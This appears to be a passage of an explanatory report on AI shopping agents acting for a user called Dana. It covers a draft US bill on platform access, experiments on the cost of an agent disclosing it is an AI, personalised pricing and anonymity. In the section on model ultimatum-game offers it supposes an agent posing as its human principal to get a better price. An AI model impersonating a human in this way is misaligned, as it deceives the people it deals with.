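Independent certifiers could check agents against published standards. A certified agent would be presumed to fulfil its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. A certifier would not be allowed to belong to a single provider or platform, or to get most of its revenue from one. Similar rules stop the owner of a certification mark from selling what it certifies.

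In return, a platform must offer agents access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It may refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or one whose user has withdrawn permission. Any fees must be proportionate to the cost and risk of providing access. If Amazon gave its own agent a special interface, it would have to offer rivals an equivalent.

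The most likely loophole is that a platform may set privacy and security standards as far as a threat makes them necessary, and refuse agents that fall short. It must file the standards with the FTC, which publishes them. It must also explain each refusal to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem, but it may keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider can appeal, but the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to answer. A refusal on November 20 could keep a shopping agent out for the whole Black Friday weekend, even if the FTC later found the refusal arbitrary.

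Platforms would also learn more about their customers from the exchange. Amazon already knows who Dana is, but a verified request would show that software is acting for her, which company provides it and what she has allowed it to do. Amazon might also see her $200 spending limit, unless the format hides it, and would learn when she stops using Muse. The draft restricts how agents use her data but not how platforms use this information, so Amazon could use it to work out which customers to win back for Alexa. A simple amendment could limit its use to checking requests.

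People who run an agent on a home computer would give up more, because the draft counts them as providers, who would have to register with the FTC.

Warner introduced the bill in July, and it had gone no further by August. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be introduced again. For now, Amazon can keep blocking Muse whether or not Meta identifies it.

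## What does disclosure cost the agent and its principal?

Even if no platform blocks it, an agent that identifies itself may get a worse deal for its principal. People may hang up on it or offer it less than they would offer a human. A shop that also learns who the principal is may raise the price.

### Sales calls and a cooperation game in 2019

The best-known figure comes from a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). The experiment randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls were about renewing a loan, according to *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026). Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

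Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and had shorter calls. They thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same. Disclosing later in the call did less damage, and so did disclosing to customers who already had experience with AI. But a seller in Europe can't rely on late disclosure, because the EU guidelines call for a notice before the first interaction.

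*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of what a bot does from the effect of what people believe about it. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Some played with a person and others with a bot, and about half of each group were misinformed about which it was.

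People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, but believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which wiped out the bots' advantage. The gap lasted through all 50 rounds. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

### Bargaining with a declared agent in 2026

The largest recent experiment on bargaining is reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026). It put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points, worth up to £3.06. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but they saw a "Human" or "AI" label on each opponent and not on themselves.

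In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled as human (£0.725 against £0.879). Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals that included them. The difference began with the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The earnings gap did not clearly change over ten rounds.

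Dana has reason to care whether people treat her agent better once they know that a human gets the money. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI was independent and others that it was a human's delegate. The gap was £0.160 in the "independent" groups and £0.148 in the "delegate" groups. That difference is well within the range of chance, though the study couldn't quite rule out a modest effect.

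*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) found that a human beneficiary helps in one respect. In the study, 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4. In one version, the AI's earnings could go to another participant.

| The other side | Average opening offer people made to it | Share of its unequal opening offers that people accepted |
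|---|---|---|
| A human | 41.7 points | 85.3% |
| An AI whose earnings benefit nobody | 38.2 points | 86.0% |
| An AI whose earnings may benefit a human | 38.3 points | 97.6% |

Both experiments suggest that people offer less to an AI even when a human is behind it. But people in Osaka were less willing to reject the AI's offer when doing so might cost another person money. Dana's agent might therefore do better to make the first offer itself and mention that it acts for a human. The evidence is thin, because each row of the table rests on repeated decisions by only 26 people. Participants also had to infer that the AI's earnings could affect someone else, because the researchers didn't tell them explicitly.

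### Whether the penalty has shrunk

In retail chat, the 2019 figure now looks far too high. Tannenbaum tested Javo, an AI sales agent, on 100 live websites between May and September 2026. Javo introduced itself by saying "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites that also had human staff answering chats, 11.26% of the visitors who wrote to Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to a person. If disclosure had cut Javo's success rate by 80%, its rate without disclosure would have been about five times the staff's.

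The trial can't measure the penalty for disclosure, because no version of the agent hid that it was a bot. People who dislike bots may never have written to it, whereas the customers in the 2019 experiment received calls they hadn't asked for. Tannenbaum's company also has a stake in the results, because it sells Javo. Still, a conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person, so a seller might accept some loss from disclosure.

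*When AI Disclosure Backfires* reports a field experiment on 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform between November 2024 and August 2025. Labelling a summary of reviews as AI-generated increased engagement early in the search but reduced later purchases, compared with the same summary without a label. People may react differently to a label on a seller than to one on a summary.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 sales calls with a current model. The best estimate is that a declared agent no longer loses most of its sales when customers choose to talk to it, but still gets offers or earnings perhaps 8% to 18% lower when it bargains with strangers. That range comes from games with small stakes. The penalty also seems to depend on what kind of AI people think they are dealing with. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), players at first cooperated less when they believed they were playing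 with a rule-based program than when they believed they were playing with a language model. Godazgar and colleagues also cite studies in which the penalty was small or undetectable, for example when the AI played fairly.

Companies would like an inexpensive way to offset the drawbacks of disclosure. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from a Portuguese university, recommends disclosing before the conversation and giving the bot humour, emojis and a personal touch. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial of a simpler idea, adding a sentence to service calls to explain why the company uses AI.

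### Disclosing the principal or the goal

A seller may lose very little by naming the principal. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest, so disclosure would have lost the bank nothing and would not have protected its customers. Similarly, in the ebook experiment, many people who recognised a promotion still chose the promoted book.

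Disclosing what the agent is trying to achieve can even be profitable. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes an experiment by Erlei on markets where customers depend on an expert's judgment, as they do with a car mechanic. Experts who cared about their customers won business from selfish rivals by delegating their decisions to an AI whose goals customers could see. When customers couldn't see the goals, they trusted AI experts less than human ones. A shopping agent could benefit in the same way if it could show that it ignores payments from sellers, but it would have to do more than say so, because a disloyal agent could easily make the same claim.

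### How agents treat declared humans and declared agents

AI agents also change their offers when they learn whether the other side is a person or an AI. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000 and whether the model was told it was playing a person or an AI, and repeated each setting 50 times.

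| Model making the offer | Average share offered | Change when the other side is a person |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33% | +27 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | +13 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | +7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | +7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | No clear change |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −24 points |

If a shop's sales bot ran on the DeepSeek model, Dana's agent might get a better price by posing as Dana than by admitting it was software. If the bot ran on Gemma, posing as Dana could lead to a worse price. These models are small or old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's sales bots, but the differences between models make it hard for an agent to know what disclosure will cost.

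The models also behaved differently depending on whether they had a principal. With $10 to divide, the larger Llama model offered another AI about 92% when playing for itself, but only about 20% when advising a human. An agent could therefore give away much of Dana's money if its instructions didn't make clear that the money was hers.

Most marketplace experiments can't be used to measure what disclosure costs because they don't vary it. In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft varied the search tools, the number of options, the sellers' tactics and the order of offers, but the customers' agents always dealt with openly declared business agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares how humans, language models and statistical models bargain under identical conditions, not how they respond to a disclosure label. Araujo and Uhlig varied the label, but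 told their models only that the other side was "a person" or an AI. None of these experiments tested how an agent treats a named principal, such as a particular person or a large hotel chain.

Microsoft's results point to an indirect cost of disclosure. The customers' agents took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. In such a market, a shop that spent two extra seconds checking an agent's credentials before making an offer could lose the sale to one that skipped the check. Both sides would benefit from fast verification and from agents that waited to compare offers.

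### Paying more because the seller knows who is buying

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same thing based on what each is willing to pay. Suppose a coat costs a shop $60, and three shoppers would pay at most $100, $150 and $200. If the shop must set one price, its best choice is $150, which sells two coats for a total profit of $180. If it knew each shopper's limit, it could charge each of them that limit, sell three coats and make $270. The $200 shopper would pay $50 more, while the $100 shopper would get a coat she wouldn't have bought at $150.

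A customer's name could help the shop estimate the most the customer would pay, because the shop can link the name to an address and past purchases. But an agent can reveal this limit without giving a name. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for wireless headphones by talking to a seller's agent. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of its customer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. In the other half, it had only a budget, between $50 and $500, and instructions to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the customer's limit.

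When the agent had a description of the customer, the estimate rose by about $100 for every $100 increase in the intended limit. With a secret budget, it rose by only $21. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation hardly helped. The estimate still rose by $93, because the agent's questions revealed what kind of customer it had. For example, a student's agent would treat a $40 difference between two models as important, while a consultant's agent would ignore it. AP2's selective disclosure can hide Dana's $200 limit from the shop, but it can't stop her agent's haggling from suggesting roughly how much she can spend.

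The experiment probably overstates how well a shop could infer a real customer's limit. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a particular limit, so the third model may have recovered a stereotype. A consultant who flies every week may still hate spending money on headphones. The experiment also measured only what a seller could infer, and nobody set a price.

No published study appears to show that shops charge more for agent purchases once they learn who the principal is. The evidence about human shoppers is stronger. Alavi and Nozari cite research in which browsing histories predicted well what people would pay, and other research in which personalised prices substantially raised sellers' profits but had mixed effects on customers. The flight-booking models promoted the expensive flight more strongly to customers who seemed well off.

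Some price differences are legitimate and depend on the shop knowing what kind of customer it has. A shop with separate wholesale prices, like Sammy Gorin's, needs to know whether the principal is a retailer, but not how much the principal could pay.

Alavi and Nozari suggest putting an anonymising intermediary between the agent and the seller, changing the customer's profile from time to time, or pooling information across customers. All three make the agent somewhat worse at choosing products its customer likes. A shop that posts one price for everybody already provides a simpler protection, since nothing the agent reveals can change what the customer pays.

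### When silence gives the buyer away

A shop may infer something about a buyer who refuses to reveal anything. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this kind of inference works for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The seller with the best goods proves it. Buyers then expect less from the sellers who stay silent, so the second-best seller has a reason to offer proof too. This continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers infer from the silence that its goods are the worst.

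With personalised prices, the process starts with the buyer willing to pay the least. Suppose the shop now charges each of the three shoppers from before 80% of the average value it infers for buyers like them.

| What happens | Who is still silent | Average value of silent buyers | Price for silent buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody proves anything | $100, $150 and $200 buyers | $150 | $120 |
| The $100 buyer proves her value and pays $80 | $150 and $200 buyers | $175 | $140 |
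| The $150 buyer does the same and pays $120 | $200 buyer | $200 | $160 |

The $100 buyer gains most, since she wouldn't have bought the coat for $120. The $150 buyer pays the same price as at the start, but now has to give up information to get it. The $200 buyer pays $40 more without telling the shop anything.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The three kinds of buyer are equally common, proof is free and impossible to fake, and everyone can provide it. The shop knows all this, sticks to its pricing rule and has no rival. Relaxing any of these can change the outcome:

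- **Proof has a cost.** The $100 and $150 buyers each gain $20 by proving their value. If the proof costs them more than that in money, effort or lost privacy, neither bothers, and the price for everyone stays at $120.
- **Some buyers have no way to prove anything.** If this is true of half the buyers of each kind, silence could mean either a high value or missing software. The silent price then settles at $130 instead of $160.
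- **A rival sells to anyone at one price.** If the coat is $125 next door, the $200 buyer goes there.
- **Nobody can certify what a coat is worth to someone.** A student card or proof of low income is only a rough substitute, so even after every buyer has shown one, the shop is still guessing.

The second point suggests that an agent can stay silent fairly safely today because few agents carry credentials that a shop can check. As credentials become common, shops will have more reason to draw conclusions from a missing one. A legal right to withhold a name wouldn't fully prevent this. Under the EU's wallet regulation, a business generally can't refuse a customer's pseudonym, but that rule alone doesn't stop the business from quoting her $160. A law would have to restrict pricing to protect the silent buyer.

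### Reasons to stay anonymous

Anonymity can help buyers avoid a higher price, but it mostly helps those who could pay more, which weakens the price argument for anonymity. In the example, the shopper who could afford only $100 does better when she can reveal who she is. Other reasons for anonymity don't depend on price.

Privacy matters more when software does the shopping. Dana might visit five shops herself, but her agent could ask two hundred about a coat in an afternoon. If it named her each time, all two hundred would learn what she was looking for, even though she bought from only one. The harm is greater if she is looking for a pregnancy test or a book about divorce.

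Some people stay anonymous for their safety. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may not want a private seller to have her name and new town. But the seller is also concerned for his safety when a stranger is coming to his home to collect a coat. Neither can reasonably demand complete anonymity while expecting the other to be identified. A marketplace that has checked both people's identities could hold their names and release them if something goes wrong.

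Companies often conceal their identity for commercial reasons when they buy. In the 1960s Disney bought land for its Florida resort through companies with unrelated names, because owners would have raised their prices if they had known who wanted it. The last few owners could also have held out for enormous sums, since the resort needed their plots. A manufacturer's agent faces a similar problem on a smaller scale when it asks for samples of an unusual part, because a supplier who recognises the manufacturer's name may guess what the company is building and tell a competitor.

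The owners who sold cheaply to Disney may feel cheated. The argument for Disney is that it created the extra value by planning the resort, and that few companies would search for good sites if every owner could claim the gain. American agency law broadly accepts this argument by allowing undisclosed principals, but a buyer can lose the deal over a false denial of its involvement. An AI agent buying for an undisclosed principal therefore has to be able to decline to answer a question without inventing an answer.

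Anonymity is harder to justify when the seller bears a risk that depends on who the buyer is, as with an order on credit. Selective disclosure is enough to meet an age limit.

An agent's provider usually knows the principal's name even when the agent withholds it from every shop. Muse can ask two hundred shops about a coat without mentioning Dana, but Meta will have a record of every question.
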